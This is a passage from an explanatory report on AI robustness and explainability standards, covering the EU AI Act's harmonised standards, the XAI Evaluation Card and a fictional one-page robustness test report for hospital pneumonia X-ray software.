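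Other official documents also mostly supply terms or processes. AI Standards Hub's *Strategies and roadmaps* lists IEEE 2802-2022, which standardises terminology for evaluating the performance and safety of AI-based medical devices. In the United States, NIST has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and a programme that develops ways to measure robustness in language, vision and robotics. An X-ray vendor can use these documents to describe a test in standard terms, but still has to choose the test and the limit.

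### One standard for everything, or one for each field?

Standards writers disagree about how specific these standards should be. A horizontal standard applies to AI systems in every field, and a vertical standard applies to one sector or use. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), favours a few horizontal requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. It also calls for the horizontal requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to guide the choice of tests.

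Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a standard can be both this general and this clear. They point out that the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies is more open to vertical standards. In it, the Commission invites specifications for particular domains where relevant and asks for at least a range of technical options that providers can choose from. They also cite two criteria for judging a harmonised standard. Its mandatory parts should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and it should cover all the relevant risks. A document like the draft Part 3 would be hard to square with the first criterion because it leaves every limit to the user.

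Their proposal has several layers:

1. Horizontal standards define the terms and general principles.
2. Standards for each domain list the perturbations that matter there, with their causes, ways to reduce the risk, and guidance on acceptable limits.
3. A public repository collects recommended tests and benchmarks, with their limitations. Providers can suggest new methods and share experience, but these contributions have no official force until the standards bodies adopt them.
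4. Regulatory sandboxes, where authorities supervise tests in close-to-real conditions, specialise by sector.

The repository is meant to stop standards from going out of date, since a benchmark can become obsolete within months. It would need steady funding and someone to remove bad entries. Tamponi and colleagues note that a similar catalogue from the OECD is not up to date.

The case for horizontal standards is mainly practical. They are easier to maintain, and a company that sells to hospitals and banks needs to learn only one set of rules. Europe's committee had 35 standards under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité, and it has missed its deadlines for the general ones. Separate robustness standards for every field could take many more years and might conflict, although Tamponi and colleagues argue that building them on shared horizontal standards would prevent conflicts.

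The evidence on measurement favours the layered approach. A single numerical limit for all fields would be meaningless because they measure changes in units that can't be converted into one another. A horizontal standard could still require every provider to state a limit, the reason for it and the margin of error. Comparable pass marks have to come from people who know which changes occur in a field and how much harm a failure does. Aviation's maximum failure rates show that a sector can agree on such numbers.

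### Standardising the report instead

People who can't agree on a measure may still be able to agree on what a tester has to disclose. Gipiškis and Kurasova propose this for explanations in the form of the XAI Evaluation Card ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). The card accompanies a metric in the way that a data sheet accompanies an electronic component. It has twelve fields in four groups:

| Group | What the card records |
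|---|---|
| Identity | The metric's name, the property it targets, and whether the evaluation involves no people, lay people or experts |
| Scope | The type of model and data, and the assumptions behind the metric |
| Validation | Whether code is available, the evidence that the metric works, how someone could game it, and when it fails |
| Relationships | Similar metrics, what to do when they disagree, and other limitations |

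The gaming field is the most unusual. In the filled-in example for the deletion metric, it records the problem of unnatural images described earlier. The disagreement field requires the developer to state which metric takes priority when metrics disagree. In the example, deletion takes priority over insertion when an auditor needs to know which features the model can't work without.

The template has no field for whether a higher or lower score is better. Such a field would be worth adding, since the card's own example reverses the direction of the original deletion score. The template also has no field for the score of a random explanation, which readers need as a baseline. Gipiškis and Kurasova describe the card as a minimum and accept that it doesn't settle which properties an explanation should have. They suggest that conferences add it to their existing checklists, starting with workshops.

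A card describes a metric, so the bank would need a separate document on its own model and explanations. For robustness, Owotogbe and colleagues set out requirements for audits of whole systems, beginning with an explicit robustness claim. They asked researchers and practitioners with experience in areas such as robustness testing, auditing and AI safety to rate the requirements. After a pilot with eight people, they recruited through GitHub and LinkedIn, and chose participants for their experience because there is no complete list of such specialists to sample from. The ratings can therefore show what informed people consider useful, but not whether audits that follow the requirements find more faults.

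A vendor can fill in every field of a standard report and still have run an easy test. Disclosure doesn't prevent this, but it lets a competent reader notice that the noise was too faint or that the test images came from the vendor's own hospital. It also lets someone else repeat the test later on a rival product and compare the two fairly. A standard report seems the most useful thing to agree on now, provided nobody treats a complete report as a pass.

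### A one-page report for the pneumonia software

The report below applies these ideas to the hospital's X-ray software. The system and all figures are fictional. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Pneumonia software, version 4.2, with its usual image processing and alarm threshold |
| Tester and access | The hospital's own team, with access to inputs, outputs and parameters |
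| Use and population | Flags pneumonia on frontal X-rays of adults in this hospital's emergency department |
| Change tested | Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 on a 256-shade scale, a level that about one X-ray in twenty exceeds here |
| Limits, set before the test | Sensitivity and specificity each fall by at most 3 points, and stay above 85% and 80% |
| Decision rule | The whole confidence interval must lie within the limit |
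| Test data | 2,400 patients who played no part in training, one X-ray each, with and without added noise; two radiologists confirmed pneumonia in 800 |
| Sensitivity | 90.0% without noise, 89.0% with it (86.8 to 91.2); drop of 1.0 point (−0.1 to 2.1). Both limits met |
| Specificity | 85.0% without noise, 82.5% with it (80.6 to 84.4); drop of 2.5 points (1.3 to 3.7). Minimum met; limit on the drop not shown to be met |
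| Explanation and purpose | A heat map to help emergency doctors decide when to overrule the software |
| Faithfulness checks | Scrambling the parameters changed the maps. In a copy retrained with a faint planted token, the maps ranked the token first in 44 of 50 images (76% to 94%) |
| Benefit to doctors | 40 doctors in two random groups read the same X-rays, including 15 that the software got wrong. They corrected 55% of the mistakes with maps and 52% with the software's answers alone, a difference of 3 points (−7 to 13). Benefit not shown |
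| Not tested | Children, other hospitals, portable machines, movement during the exposure, deliberate attacks |
| Test again | After any change of software, X-ray machine or hardware, and otherwise every six months |

The software would pass on specificity under the draft ISO/IEC rule, because the measured drop of 2.5 points is below the limit of 3. The result is inconclusive under the hospital's stricter rule, which applies the limit to the upper end of the interval. If the true drop is 2.5 points and the noise changes answers at the same rate, the hospital would need about 10,000 patients without pneumonia, instead of 1,600, to bring the upper end down to 3.

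The hospital might decide that this isn't worth the effort, since a slightly larger drop in specificity would cause some extra false alarms but no additional missed cases. It has less reason to pay extra for the heat maps. The heat maps highlighted the planted token in most images, but the trial gives no good evidence that they help doctors catch the software's mistakes.
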